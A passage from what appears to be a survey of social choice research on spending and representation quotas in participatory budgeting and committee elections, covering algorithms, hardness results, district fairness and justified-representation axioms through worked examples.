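Filling each floor with the group's top scorers is enough for committees with one label per candidate, but not when projects differ in cost. Suppose the town could also install a lift, which costs 80 and has four approvals. As the most popular accessibility project, the lift would fill a floor of one project, but only the garden would still fit into the budget. Together they would have 9 approvals, compared with 12 for the hall and the sign.

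Dynamic programming finds the best outcome by recording only the cheapest way to reach each intermediate result. Patel and colleagues use it in two stages, first within each category and then across categories. With approval ballots and quotas on the number of projects, it works like this:

1. Start a table T for each category. The entry T(t, v) is the lowest cost of any t projects in the category that have v approvals between them. At first the table contains only T(0, 0) = 0, and all other entries are infinite.
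2. Go through the category's projects one at a time. For a project with cost c and a approvals, update every entry to the smaller of T(t, v) and T(t−1, v−a) + c, using the entries from before this project. The first option leaves the project out and the second includes it.
3. After the last project, delete every entry for which t is below the category's floor or above its cap. For each number of approvals v, keep the cheapest remaining entry.
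4. Merge the categories one after another. For each total number of approvals, find the cheapest way to divide it between the categories merged so far and the next one.
5. Choose the highest total whose cost is within the budget.

The accessibility table starts with an entry for no projects at a cost of 0. The sign adds an entry for one project with 3 approvals at a cost of 1. The ramp adds two entries, one for the ramp alone with 2 approvals at a cost of 20, and one for both projects with 5 approvals at a cost of 21. The floor of one project removes the entry for no projects. Recreation has no floor, so its table keeps entries for 0, 5, 9 and 14 approvals, at costs of 0, 20, 80 and 100.

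In the merged table, the lowest cost for 12 approvals is 81, which pays for the hall and the sign. Every higher approval total costs at least 101, which is over budget, so the town funds those two projects.

The table stays small because n voters can give m projects at most n·m approvals. If projects can have any numerical value, Patel and colleagues first round the values to keep the table small. The result then has at least 1 − ε times the best possible value, where the organisers choose the error ε. A smaller error makes the calculation slower.

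### Why money floors are harder

Keeping only the cheapest set works for floors on the number of projects, but it can fail for floors on spending. Suppose two sets of accessibility projects have the same approvals and cost 10 and 16. The table would keep only the first, although only the second meets a spending floor of 15. Keeping the cheapest set does work for a spending cap, because a cheaper set with the same approvals is always at least as good.

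To enforce a money floor, one can instead record the most approvals obtainable at each exact level of spending in a category. The accessibility category would have entries for spending 0, 1, 20 and 21, and the floor of 15 would rule out the first two. But with a budget of €10 million and prices in whole euros, the table can need ten million entries per category.

No method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Patel and colleagues show this with a single category. Suppose its projects cost €1 million in total, and the budget and the floor are both €500,000. The city must then find projects that cost exactly €500,000, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Even finding a feasible outcome is therefore NP-hard, whatever the voters want. The same argument applies to satisfaction floors when projects can have arbitrary values. Satisfaction floors are easier with approval ballots because the table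 already records the number of approvals, so one can delete the entries below the floor.

Patel and colleagues obtain fast algorithms for the hard cases by allowing small violations:

| Quota on | Total value | Category quotas | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | At least 1 − ε of the best | Met exactly | Respected |
| Satisfaction | At least 1 − ε of the best | Off by up to a fraction ε | Respected |
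| Money | At least the best | Off by up to a fraction ε | Exceeded by up to a fraction ε |

With ε = 0.05, a category with a floor of €200,000 might receive only €190,000, and a city with €1 million might spend €1.05 million. A city that cannot overspend could run the algorithm with a slightly smaller budget, but it would then be guaranteed only to match the best outcome for that smaller budget, and a category could still fall short of its floor.

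### When categories overlap

A ramp at a school in the north of a city could count towards accessibility, education and the northern district. When categories overlap like this, the procedure has to track spending in several at once, whereas it can finish separate categories one at a time. Three categories with caps of 100 units each have 101³ combinations of spending, or about a million, and ten such categories have more than 10²⁰.

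This problem does not arise when groups are nested, as when neighbourhoods lie within districts and districts within the city. Jain and colleagues start with the smallest areas. They delete the entries in each neighbourhood's table that exceed its cap, merge the neighbourhood tables into district tables, apply the district caps, and continue up to the whole city. This gives an exact answer in polynomial time.

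Two independent ways of sorting projects, such as by street and by theme, already make the problem NP-hard. Jain and colleagues prove this with a construction that we can illustrate with streets. In each street, the city can plant trees or build a cycle lane. Both cost the same, and the street's cap pays for only one of them, but costs differ from street to street. Tree planting and cycle lanes each have a citywide cap of half the total cost of one project per street. Funding a project in every street then requires dividing the streets into two sets with equal total costs, which is the NP-hard partition problem. In committee elections, by contrast, the problem with two independent attributes is tractable if the score is additive. If projects can belong to three groups, the budgeting problem is NP-hard even when every project costs the same and there is only one voter, who approves every project.

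As in committee elections, overlapping floors can make it hard to find any feasible outcome. Rey and colleagues prove this using the set-splitting problem, which asks whether objects can be coloured with two colours so that every given set contains both. If the objects are projects, the sets are categories, and the colours mean "funded" and "not funded", this is the same problem as requiring at least one funded and one unfunded project in every category. This holds even if the city has enough money for every project.

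These results concern the worst case, and several common situations are easier:

- **Few categories.** As with candidates, one can sort projects by their combination of labels, which gives at most eight types for three groups. Jain and colleagues compute a table for each type and then try all ways of combining the tables. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of groups, but the time grows very quickly as groups are added.
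- **Few projects that break the nesting.** If five projects prevent the groups from being nested, there are 32 ways to fund or reject them. One can try each and solve the rest as a nested problem.
- **Categories that overlap only with their neighbours.** Rey and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on how many overlapping categories one must keep track of at the same time, and not just on how many there are.

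Jain and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that, for any number g of capped groups, reaches at least 1/(g+2) of the highest possible number of approvals. With ten groups, the guarantee is only a twelfth, which is too weak to justify an actual budget. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum when the number of groups is as large as the square of the number of projects.

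Officials can also care about computing time. One of the paper's authors tried to persuade the deputy mayor of a medium-sized city to adopt participatory budgeting, and met strong criticism over the computing resources it might need.

### Quotas and strategic voting

Overlapping quotas can also give voters a reason to vote insincerely. Goyal, Sarmasarkar and Goel (2023), in *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions*, study funding floors and caps for nested categories. They use knapsack voting, in which each voter selects a set of projects that fits within the budget. When all projects cost the same and voters care only about how much of their own selection the city funds, no voter can gain by voting insincerely. Goyal and colleagues show that this remains true with nested floors and caps but can fail when quotas overlap in other ways.

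For example, suppose a city can afford three projects of equal cost but may fund only one in each category. A market hall belongs to three categories. Its rivals are a playground in the first category, a pond in the second and a kiosk in the third, so the city can build either the market hall or all three rivals. The other voters cast 8 votes for the market hall and 2 for each rival.

The last voter wants only the playground. If they vote honestly, for the playground alone, then the playground, pond and kiosk get 7 votes in total and the market hall wins. If they also vote for the pond and the kiosk, the total rises to 9 and the playground wins. With nested quotas, voting for unwanted projects cannot help in this way.

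### Donations

Residents can sometimes add their own money to a public budget, and this affects which projects are affordable. Rey and Maly describe a model by Chen, Lackner and Maly (2022) that combines donations with quotas on the number of projects in each category, and the categories may overlap. Voters score the projects and may donate to particular ones, which reduces the public money those projects need.

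A donation can benefit people who give nothing. In the town with a floor of one accessibility project, the best outcome was the hall and the sign. If someone donates 1 unit towards the garden, its public cost falls to 19 and the town can afford it as well as the hall and the sign, which leaves nobody worse off.

But a donation can harm people who cannot afford to give. Suppose someone pays the full 20 for the ramp instead. The ramp now meets the accessibility floor without public money, so the town can spend its 100 on the hall and the garden. This outcome has 16 approvals, more than any other affordable set that meets the floor. However, the town no longer funds the sign, so a voter who approves only the sign loses the one funded project they approved.

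Chen, Lackner and Maly therefore look for rules under which no voter is less satisfied than if the city had ignored all donations. In the example, such a rule could fund the hall, the sign and the donated ramp, for a total of 14 approvals. This would leave the ramp's supporters better off and no one worse off. Rey and Maly report that several rules meet this condition. The condition protects voters without money from losses but does not give them an equal share of the gains, so wealthier residents can still direct more of the spending towards projects they like.

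### Limits in city budgets

Most spending limits used in practice are geographic. Amsterdam sets separate budget limits for its neighbourhoods, according to Kwacz and colleagues. Rey and Maly describe the city as running several local processes instead of one general vote. In Paris, residents vote on projects for their own district together with projects for the whole city. Aziz and Shah (2020) explain in *Participatory Budgeting* that cities that divide the process by district typically fix each district's budget before residents propose projects.

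Separate budgets guarantee that money is available for every district, but caps in a single citywide vote do not. Jain and colleagues suggest that a city like Paris, with 20 districts, could cap each district at 10 percent of the budget. Ten districts could still use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the other ten. Lowering the cap to 5 percent would prevent this, but if some districts had too few affordable projects, the city could not spend their share elsewhere.

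Kwacz and colleagues mention that Katowice, Poland, restricts the joint selection of conflicting projects. If two proposals need the same plot of land, for instance, the city can put them in a category capped at one project.

A limit can also apply to ballots. In a 2020 vote in Austin, Texas, the online budgeting tool limited how much money participants could take from the police department. Goyal and colleagues report that some groups objected and that the city held a follow-up vote without the limit. They recommend applying quotas only to the outcome, because limits on ballots complicate voting and prevent people from expressing what they want.

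A city can use the same model to reserve money for disadvantaged areas, by labelling projects with their location and setting a spending floor for those areas. The floor guarantees spending there, but not that residents get what they want, because a car park for commuters would count as much as a clinic of the same cost. District fairness addresses this by setting a floor on the satisfaction of each district's own voters.

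## Floors for named groups of voters

A quota on candidates or projects restricts which ones win, but does not ensure that the people it is meant to help wanted them. Organisers can instead label voters by population and set a floor on how much of what each population wants is included in the outcome. The ballots then determine which candidates or projects count towards the floor. Officials need more information than they would for a quota on candidates, because they must know which population each ballot came from. They must also define what a population wants when its members disagree.

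### A committee for each population

Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, solves the second problem by holding a separate count for each population. ("DiRe" stands for "diverse and representative".) Voters rank all m candidates. A first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0, which is the Borda rule. The procedure for a committee of k members is:

1. For each population P, count only its own ballots and find the committee W(P) of k members that would have won.
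2. Keep only those committees that include at least floor(P) members of W(P) for every population P, and that also meet the floors for labelled groups of candidates.
3. Elect the remaining committee with the highest score from all the ballots.

Relia's example has two seats, three voters from California and one from Illinois. The Californians all rank the candidates in the order A, B, C, D, and the Illinois voter ranks them D, B, C, A.

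| Candidate | Gender | Points from California | Points from Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | Man | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | Woman | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | Woman | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Voting alone, California would elect A and B, and Illinois would elect B and D. Suppose the rules require at least one man, one woman and one member of the committee each state would elect alone.

- A and B have the highest score, 17. They meet the floors for both states, because B is on both states' committees, but neither is a woman.
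- A and C have 13 points, the most of any pair with a man and a woman. But neither is on the Illinois committee.
- B and C have 12 points and meet all four floors.

A and D also have 12 points and meet all four floors, so the result is a tie, although Relia mentions only B and C.

The first two committees show that diversity among the members and representation of the voters are separate goals, even when voters and candidates have the same labels. If the three Californians were men and the Illinois voter a woman, the committee of A and C would include a woman but neither of the two candidates the female voter would have elected.

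These floors need not be proportional. Illinois has one of the four voters, which entitles it to half a seat, so an axiom that requires two voters for a seat would guarantee it nothing. Relia notes that organisers can make the floors proportional by setting each one to the population's share of the seats, rounded down. A floor also ignores rank within W(P), so electing Illinois's second choice satisfies it as well as electing its first. If a population is divided, W(P) may contain nobody whom the population's internal minority likes.

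Floors for voters are harder to compute than floors for candidates. With an additive score, quotas on candidates become NP-hard only at three attributes, whereas Relia proves that floors for voters are NP-hard with just one. Although each voter belongs to only one state, a candidate can be on the committees of many states. Finding k candidates who include at least one member of every state's committee therefore resembles the street-map problem, with states in place of streets. The problem is still manageable for small committees if there are only floors for voters and each floor is one. A computer can pick a state that has no winner yet, try each of the k members of its committee in turn, and repeat until the seats run out. This gives at most kᵏ cases, or 46,656 for six seats, however many candidates stand.

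### What the floors cost in experiments

Relia tested the model on artificial elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and six seats. Voters and candidates had up to four attributes each, and each attribute divided them at random into two to six groups. Relia also drew each population's floor at random, from one to six seats.

The experiments used the Borda, Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe scoring rules. Chamberlin–Courant counts only the points that each voter gives to their favourite member of the committee. Monroe works similarly but assigns the same number of voters to each member. Both aim to give as many voters as possible a member they like.

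The more attributes there were, the more often no committee could meet all the floors. With Borda scoring, no committee met them all in any election with more than two candidate attributes and one voter attribute. When there were as many seats as floors, a committee could meet every floor, but with four floors per seat it could meet only 49 percent of them. Much of this happened because the floors were set at random and could easily add up to more seats than existed. When the floors for each candidate attribute added up to less than six, a feasible committee existed in all but one election.

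With a single attribute, the best feasible committee kept 99 to 100 percent of the score possible without floors. In the hardest combinations that still had a feasible committee, the best one kept 43 percent under Borda, 49 percent under Chamberlin–Courant and 48 percent under Monroe.

Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe met more of the voters' floors than Borda did, but Relia found that they failed to meet the floors of smaller populations disproportionately often. Relia concluded that rules meant to be proportional do not protect small populations well enough. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the floors did not depend on population size. A population of five voters could have a floor of six seats, which is more than proportionality would justify.

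Relia also used two sets of real votes. In the Eurovision Song Contest data, 26 countries ranked ten songs, and the task was to choose five. Requiring a song from each region kept 97 percent of the score, requiring one in each language kept 88 percent, and requiring both kept 82 percent. In the United Nations data, 193 countries voted on 81 resolutions in 2014, and the task was to choose twelve. One floor required two resolutions on each topic, and another required six that counted as significant votes. Each floor alone kept 99 percent of the score, but no selection met both. These floors appear to apply to labels on the songs and resolutions, so the results give little evidence of how much floors for groups of voters would lower the score.

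### Sharing the cost between populations

Two groups of voters can both reach their floors and still fare very differently, because one may get its favourites and the other its last choices. *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* (Relia, 2022) gives an example with ten voters from California, nine from Illinois, eight candidates and four seats. Each state votes as a bloc, and the committees the two states would elect on their own have no member in common. The rules require two members from each of those committees, two men and two women, and two members of each of two racial groups.

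All three committees below meet these floors. They all include California's first and third choices and differ only in the members they take from the Illinois committee.

| Illinois choices elected | Total score | Points per California voter | Points per Illinois voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and fourth | 286 | 16 | 14 |
| First and fourth | 285 | 15 | 15 |
| First and third | 284 | 14 | 16 |

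The highest-scoring committee favours the larger state. Replacing Illinois's second choice with its first gives each of the nine Illinois voters one more point and takes one from each of the ten Californians. The total falls by only one point, and each state now has its favourite candidate and the same number of points as the other.

Relia proposes three standards for sharing the loss: every population should see its favourite elected, every population should give the committee the same number of points, or the points should be equal after weighting. The weighted standard counts only the elected members of a population's own committee, and divides their points by the most that population could have given to as many members as its floor guarantees. In the example, only the last committee in the table meets the weighted standard, because each state gets its first and third choices. But Illinois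 gives that committee more points in total, 16 to 14.

Relia compared the standards on United Nations votes from 2000 to 2020, again choosing twelve resolutions for each year. Selections that gave every continent its favourite scored 88 percent as high as the best selection that met the floors. Selections that equalised weighted points scored 94 percent as high, but those that equalised total points scored only 48 percent as high. Selections that were fair to every continent and every economic group of countries could still be unfair to the economically underdeveloped countries of Africa.

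### District fairness

Relia leaves open how high the floors should be. For city districts, Hershkowitz, Kahng and colleagues (2021), in *District-Fair Participatory Budgeting*, derive them from the ballots and the budget. Each district i has a share b(i) of the money, usually in proportion to its population, and the shares add up to the whole budget. A district's satisfaction with an outcome can be the number of approvals that its residents gave to the funded projects. Let f(i) be the highest satisfaction that district i could buy with b(i) alone. An outcome W is district-fair if

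satisfaction of district i with W ≥ f(i) for every district i

A district-fair outcome always exists. If each district holds its own election and buys the best projects it can afford with its share, the combined cost is at most the sum of the shares, which is the budget. Each district reaches its floor through its own purchases and may also benefit from other districts' projects. The aim is to find the district-fair outcome with the most approvals across the whole city.

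With a joint vote, a city also doesn't have to divide the budget beforehand or have residents choose one district to vote in. Paris does both. In 2016 it set aside €64.3 million for district projects and €30 million for citywide ones, and Hershkowitz and colleagues object that voters have no influence on this split. Paris has to let residents choose their district because many live in one and work in another.

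A town with €100,000 illustrates what residents can gain from a joint vote. Its 60 residents in North have a share of €60,000, and its 40 residents in South have a share of €40,000.

| Project | Cost | Approvals in North | Approvals in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | €70,000 | 45 | 28 |
| Playground | €30,000 | 45 | 0 |
| Market square | €30,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Sports court | €30,000 | 35 | 0 |
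| Reading room | €40,000 | 0 | 25 |

Neither district can afford the footbridge alone. In separate elections, North would fund the playground and the square, which sets its floor at 85 approvals, and South would fund the reading room, which sets its floor at 25.

| Method | Funded projects | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals, no floors | Playground, square, court | 120 | 0 | 120 |
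| Separate elections | Playground, square, reading room | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Best district-fair outcome | Footbridge, playground | 90 | 28 | 118 |

Both districts do better with the footbridge and the playground than with separate elections. The town's total approvals are only two lower than in the outcome that leaves South with nothing.

The guarantee covers each district's total but not its individual residents. Twelve people in South do not approve the footbridge, and if they all wanted the reading room, they lose the only project they would have got from a separate election. Under a district-fair outcome, though, no district could make all its residents better off by taking its share of the money and spending it itself. This is like the core, except that only whole districts can object. Because of this restriction, a district-fair outcome exists even when voters can give projects different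 weights, whereas the core can then be empty.

### Finding a district-fair outcome

Finding some district-fair outcome is easy if costs and approval counts are not too large, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Hershkowitz and colleagues prove this even for projects of equal cost and districts with a single voter each. For example, a city might have 30 districts that each need one local project to reach their floor, where every local project serves exactly three districts. If ten projects can serve all 30 districts, the city has more money left for other, very popular projects. Deciding whether ten such projects exist is the exact-cover problem, which is NP-hard. For a town with two or three districts, dynamic programming still finds the best outcome, but its table grows exponentially with the number of districts.

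A city willing to spend twice its budget could avoid the problem by funding both the most popular affordable outcome and the winners of separate elections. Hershkowitz and colleagues reduce this to about 1.647 times the budget by relaxing the floors slightly. Their fast algorithm finds an outcome whose number of approvals is as close as desired to that of the best district-fair outcome. It guarantees fairness up to one project, meaning each district either reaches its floor or would reach it if the city funded one more project.

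The algorithm tracks how much money an outcome saves the districts. If a district with a share of €40,000 would need only another €15,000 to reach its floor, the outcome has saved it €25,000. This calculation allows districts to buy fractions of projects. The first stage spends roughly the city's budget on popular projects that together save the districts at least 35.3 percent of the budget. The second stage spends at most another 64.7 percent of the budget on further projects, until every district is within one project of its floor. A randomised version is very likely to stay within about 1.37 times the budget. These are worst-case limits, so the actual overspending may be smaller.

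A city that cannot overspend can divide its budget by 1.647 before running the algorithm. Each district's floor then depends on what the district could buy with about 61 percent of its share.

Hershkowitz and colleagues call fairness up to one project a mild relaxation, which is true for a district whose share pays for dozens of projects but not for a district that can afford only one. In the example, funding the playground, the square and the court gives South nothing, yet the outcome passes the test because adding the footbridge would give South 28 approvals, more than its floor of 25.

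A lottery avoids overspending. For any small error ε, Hershkowitz and colleagues can quickly construct a lottery in which every possible outcome is within the budget and has at least as many approvals as the best district-fair outcome. Each district's average satisfaction is at least f(i) − ε. The method works as follows:

1. Merge all the districts into one, whose preferences and floor are a weighted average of theirs. At first, all weights are equal.
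2. Find the affordable outcome with the most approvals that meets this single floor.
3. Raise the weight of each district that fell short of its own floor, and lower the weights of those that exceeded theirs.
4. Repeat many times, then draw one of the outcomes at random.

In the example, a lottery could choose the footbridge and the playground 25 times out of 28, and the three North projects the other three times. South would average 25 approvals, exactly its floor, but it would get nothing in about one draw out of nine. Because most cities repeat the vote regularly, Hershkowitz and colleagues suggest giving a district that loses the draw a larger share of the next budget.

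### Fairness over several years

Lackner, Maly and Rey (2021), in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, make this kind of compensation the basis of their model. They divide voters into types, such as districts, age groups or income groups, and add up each type's welfare over successive votes. They measure welfare in three ways and average each measure over the members of a type:

- **Satisfaction** is the cost of the funded projects that a voter approves.
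- **Relative satisfaction** divides this cost by the highest that any affordable outcome could have given the voter.
- **Share** divides the cost of each funded project equally among its supporters, and adds up a voter's portions.

In one example, a town with three residents in one district and two in another spends up to 10 units a year. After two years of funding the most popular projects, satisfaction is 17⅔ in the first district and 8 in the second. In the third year, the town can equalise satisfaction by funding a single project that costs 9⅔ and that both residents of the second district want. To equalise the districts' shares, which are 5⅓ and 2, it would have to fund two other projects instead. No choice of projects equalises relative satisfaction that year. The town therefore has to decide which measure to equalise before it can compensate the second district.

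Complete equality is sometimes impossible. Suppose two residents want different projects in the first year, when the town can afford only one, and the same project in every later year. Whoever wins the first vote then stays ahead by the same amount forever on all three measures.

Lackner and colleagues therefore also consider two weaker goals. One is to minimise inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Checking whether an outcome achieves this is computationally hard even for a single vote with two voters. The other is for the ratio between the types' welfare to approach one over time, as it does for the two residents. They prove that this is always possible for relative satisfaction with two types, but leave open the case of more types. For satisfaction and share it can be impossible, in particular when members of the same type want different things.

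Sreedurga (2024), in *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting*, studies a different setting, in which a project can receive any fraction of the budget. The projects lie along a line, and voters like a project less the further it is from their favourite. Sreedurga groups voters by attributes such as gender or location and selects projects to represent each group. Two group-entitlement guarantees, one weak and one strong, ensure fairness between groups, and a separate condition requires the rule to treat all members of a group alike. Sreedurga identifies the voting rules that satisfy these conditions.

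### Sensitive data and the choice of groups

Masařík and colleagues' objection to sensitive data and a prior choice of groups applies to all these methods.

The concern about data is weakest for districts, since a city usually knows where its voters live. Officials also don't need to record how each person voted, because Relia's floors and district fairness use only the combined result for each population. Separate ballot boxes would be enough. For ethnicity, income or disability, voters would have to declare their group when they vote. In a very small group, even the combined result reveals individual votes. In Relia's first example, Illinois has a single voter, so its committee is that voter's top two candidates.

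Choosing the right groups is harder. The United Nations votes show that floors for continents and for economic groups can miss the poorer countries of one continent. A floor for every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because four yes-or-no attributes produce 16 combinations, more than most committees have seats.

A proportional rule avoids both problems and may make some floors unnecessary. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* (2023) compares district and citywide votes using real ballots. It finds that cities with a proportional rule could often stop dividing the vote by district, and that this would increase voters' overall satisfaction.

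But this finding describes what usually happens, whereas district fairness is a guarantee that holds even if a district's residents disagree about what to build.

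## Minorities that justified representation leaves out

Unlike district fairness, the justified-representation axioms protect only voters who agree with one another and are numerous enough. On some ballots, floors and axioms still lead to the same committees.

### When voters form separate blocks

Suppose the voters divide into blocks, and the voters in each block approve the same candidates, whom nobody outside the block approves. Each block G has a floor of ⌊k·|G|/n⌋ seats, its proportional share rounded down, and we assume it approves at least that many candidates. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) explains that meeting every floor is called lower quota in apportionment theory, the study of how to divide seats among parties. A committee meets every floor if and only if it satisfies PJR, and the same is true of EJR.

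PJR implies the floors. A block G with a floor ℓ of at least one seat has at least ℓ·n/k voters, and they agree on at least ℓ candidates, so the block is ℓ-cohesive. PJR then requires that its members between them approve at least ℓ winners, and these must be the block's own candidates. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) contains this half of the proof.

For the other half, suppose a committee meets the floors, and take any ℓ-cohesive group S. Its members all approve a common candidate, so they belong to one block G. Since S is no larger than G, ℓ is at most k·|G|/n, and because ℓ is a whole number, it is at most the block's floor. The committee therefore includes at least ℓ of the block's candidates, and every member of S approves all of them. This is more than EJR requires. EJR implies PJR, so the three conditions are equivalent. According to *Beyond Lower Quota*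 (2026), the equivalence extends to EJR+, a stronger axiom under which a group needs to agree on only one unelected candidate.

JR asks for much less. It gives one seat to each block with at least n/k voters, however large the block is.

The floors never add up to more than k, but they often add up to less, and neither approach then determines who gets the remaining seats. Lackner and Skowron compare three apportionment methods for ten seats and blocks of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 voters:

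| Voters in block | 60 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of seats | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Floor | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D'Hondt | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest remainder | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D'Hondt gives each seat in turn to the block with the most voters per seat, counting the seat it would receive. Sainte-Laguë divides each block's number of voters by 1, 3, 5 and so on instead of 1, 2, 3, which helps small blocks. The largest remainder method is also called Hamilton's rule. Proportional Approval Voting and Phragmén's rule allocate seats as D'Hondt does on such ballots, so the eight voters get nothing.

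### A centrist minority in simulations

Voters seldom form separate blocks. *Modeling Representation of Minorities Under Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Laslier and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on how different rules treat a minority whose preferences overlap with those of its neighbours. The researchers placed 250 voters on a two-dimensional political map, with 100 on the left, 100 on the right and 50 in the centre. Voters ranked 600 candidates, spread evenly over the map, by distance. Over 65 elections, with committees of up to 97 members, the researchers counted how many winners were closest to the central group.

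The centrists were 20 percent of the electorate. The single transferable vote and a greedy version of Monroe's rule both gave them about 20 percent of the seats, and their share varied less under Greedy Monroe. Chamberlin–Courant gave them more than their share, as did a rule under which each voter names one candidate and the top k win. Randomly drawn single-seat districts gave them less than their share.

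In a sample election for 34 seats, Bloc voting, which gives a point to each of a voter's top 34 candidates, elected no one from the centre. Electing the candidates with the highest Borda scores filled the committee with centrists, because voters on the left and right both ranked them above candidates from the opposite side. Faliszewski and colleagues warn that the results might not hold for a minority elsewhere on the map. The results also depended on the candidates' positions. When these followed the same distribution as the voters', all the rules designed for proportional representation came close to 20 percent.

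These centrists were numerous, had similar views and could choose among many nearby candidates. Each of the three classes of ballots below removes one of the conditions a group needs for a claim. Each has 100 voters, and nobody outside the minority supports what it wants.

### Too small

Ten seats are available. Eight voters approve only m1, and the other 92 approve a1 to a10. The threshold is ten voters per seat.

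Electing a1 to a10 satisfies EJR. The eight supporters of m1 are too few to form a cohesive group, and they share no approved candidate with anyone else, so every cohesive group consists only of the other 92 voters. Each of those voters approves all ten winners, and no group can claim more than ten.

Proportional Approval Voting chooses this committee because the majority's tenth candidate adds 92/10 = 9.2 points to the score, while m1 would add only 8. Phragmén's rule also chooses it. If a seat costs 1 and every voter earns money at a rate of 1, the majority can buy its tenth seat at time 10/92, or about 0.109, while the minority could not buy a seat for m1 until time 1/8, or 0.125.

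Under the Method of Equal Shares, the 92 voters together start with enough money for 9.2 seats and buy nine. They have 0.2 of a seat's price left and the minority has 0.8, so neither group can afford the tenth seat. If the organisers let Phragmén's rule continue from these balances, the majority earns its missing 0.8 before the minority earns its missing 0.2, and a10 wins.

A floor of one seat for the minority would elect m1 together with nine of the majority's candidates. This committee also satisfies EJR, because the 92 majority voters can claim at most nine seats. EJR therefore allows m1 to win but doesn't require it. A committee of 13 would remove the problem, because the threshold would fall to 7.7 voters and the eight minority voters would have a claim to a seat.

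### Divided

Now suppose the minority has 20 voters, enough for two seats out of ten, but each approves a different candidate. The other 80 voters approve a1 to a10.

Each minority candidate has only one supporter, but under EJR a group needs at least ten voters who support the same candidate to claim a seat. Electing a1 to a10 therefore satisfies EJR again. This committee is also in the core, which doesn't require a group to agree on the same candidates. The 20 voters could claim two seats, but all of them would have to gain, and two candidates can benefit only two of them.

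A floor of two seats for the minority's candidates is compatible with EJR, since EJR entitles the 80 voters to only eight seats. But it still leaves 18 of the 20 minority voters without anyone they approve of. District fairness has the same limit, because this group could get at most two approvals from two seats of its own.

Whether the floor is worthwhile depends on preferences that the ballots don't record. It helps the 18 voters if they would rather have some member from their own community than none. If they disagree because they want different things, the floor mostly helps the two winners and their supporters.

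The minority could also protect itself by coordinating. If ten of its members approved one common candidate, JR would guarantee that at least one of them approves a winner. Two such groups would each have a claim to a seat, but three groups of seven, seven and six would have none. Enlarging the committee is not a practical remedy, because a candidate with one supporter has a claim only when there are 100 seats.

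### Too costly

In an example of the third class, a city has a budget of 100. Fifteen voters approve only a ramp that costs 20, and the other 85 approve ten projects that cost 10 each.

The minority is large and united, but its share of the budget is 15, which is less than the price of the ramp. Under the budgeting version of EJR, a group has a claim only to projects that its share can pay for in full, so the city can fund the ten other projects and leave the 15 voters with nothing. They would have a claim if the ramp cost 15 or if the budget were 134.

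Equal Shares would come close to funding the ramp. The 85 voters buy eight projects for 80 and have 5 left, and the ramp's supporters have 15. Neither group can afford anything more, so the method stops with 20 unspent, exactly the price of the ramp. Whether the ramp is funded then depends on the rule for spending leftover money. If the city goes by the number of votes, it would fund two more of the majority's projects instead.

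A spending floor of 15 for accessibility, equal to the minority's share, forces the city to fund the ramp and leaves 80 for other projects, enough for eight. The floor is compatible with EJR because the majority's share of 85 would also pay for only eight whole projects. District fairness would not help the 15 minority voters even if they formed their own district, because they can buy nothing they want with 15 and their guaranteed minimum would therefore be zero.

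### Rules that help smaller groups

Some rules help small minorities without specifying which groups to help. One is a variant of Proportional Approval Voting that gives 1 point for a voter's first approved winner, 1/3 for the second, 1/5 for the third, and so on. Lackner and Skowron show that it extends the Sainte-Laguë method. In the first class, the majority's tenth candidate would add 92/19, or about 4.8 points, while m1 would add 8, so m1 wins.

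This can deprive a larger group of seats it has a claim to. Suppose one block has 64 voters and six others have six each. The large block's floor is six of the ten seats. Its sixth candidate would add only 64/11, or about 5.8 points, while the first candidate of a small block adds 6. The large block therefore gets only five seats, which violates PJR.

The approval version of Monroe's rule instead assigns the same number of voters to each committee member and maximises the number who approve their assigned member. In the first class, at most 92 voters approve their assigned member if a1 to a10 win, but replacing one of them with m1 raises the number to 98. In the second class, electing two minority candidates raises the number from 80 to 82. The rule thus elects as many minority candidates as the floors would.

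When n is divisible by k, as it is here, Monroe's rule satisfies PJR and gives separate blocks the same number of seats as the largest remainder method. But it can fail EJR, because it counts at most one approved winner per voter. Finding the winning committee is also NP-hard.

An upper limit on every block can have a similar effect. *Beyond Lower Quota* studies upper quota, which limits a block to its share of seats, rounded up. In the divided class, the 80 voters could then win only eight seats, and the other two would go to minority candidates. In the first class, the majority's share of 9.2 rounds up to ten, so the limit has no effect.

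### Lower thresholds

A more direct way to protect small groups is to lower the threshold. In *Justified Representation*, Casey and Elkind (2025) replace n/k with the Droop quota, so a group needs more than ℓ·n/(k+1) voters to claim ℓ seats. They prove that a committee satisfying the stronger version of each axiom always exists. The difference is greatest for small committees. With one seat, ordinary JR matters only if every voter approves the same candidate, whereas the Droop version protects a majority.

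In the first class, a claim to one seat would need more than 9.09 voters, so the eight still have no claim. The change also leaves them worse off, because ten seats now need more than 90.9 voters and the majority has 92. The Droop versions of PJR and EJR therefore require electing a1 to a10, and a floor that gave m1 a seat would violate both.

Becker and Frank (2026), in *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, let the threshold depend on the ballots. They multiply it by a factor α, so that a group S can claim ℓ seats if

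|S| ≥ α·ℓ·n/k

and its members agree on at least ℓ candidates. A smaller α protects smaller groups. They call the resulting axioms α-JR and α-EJR, and look for the committee that allows the lowest α.

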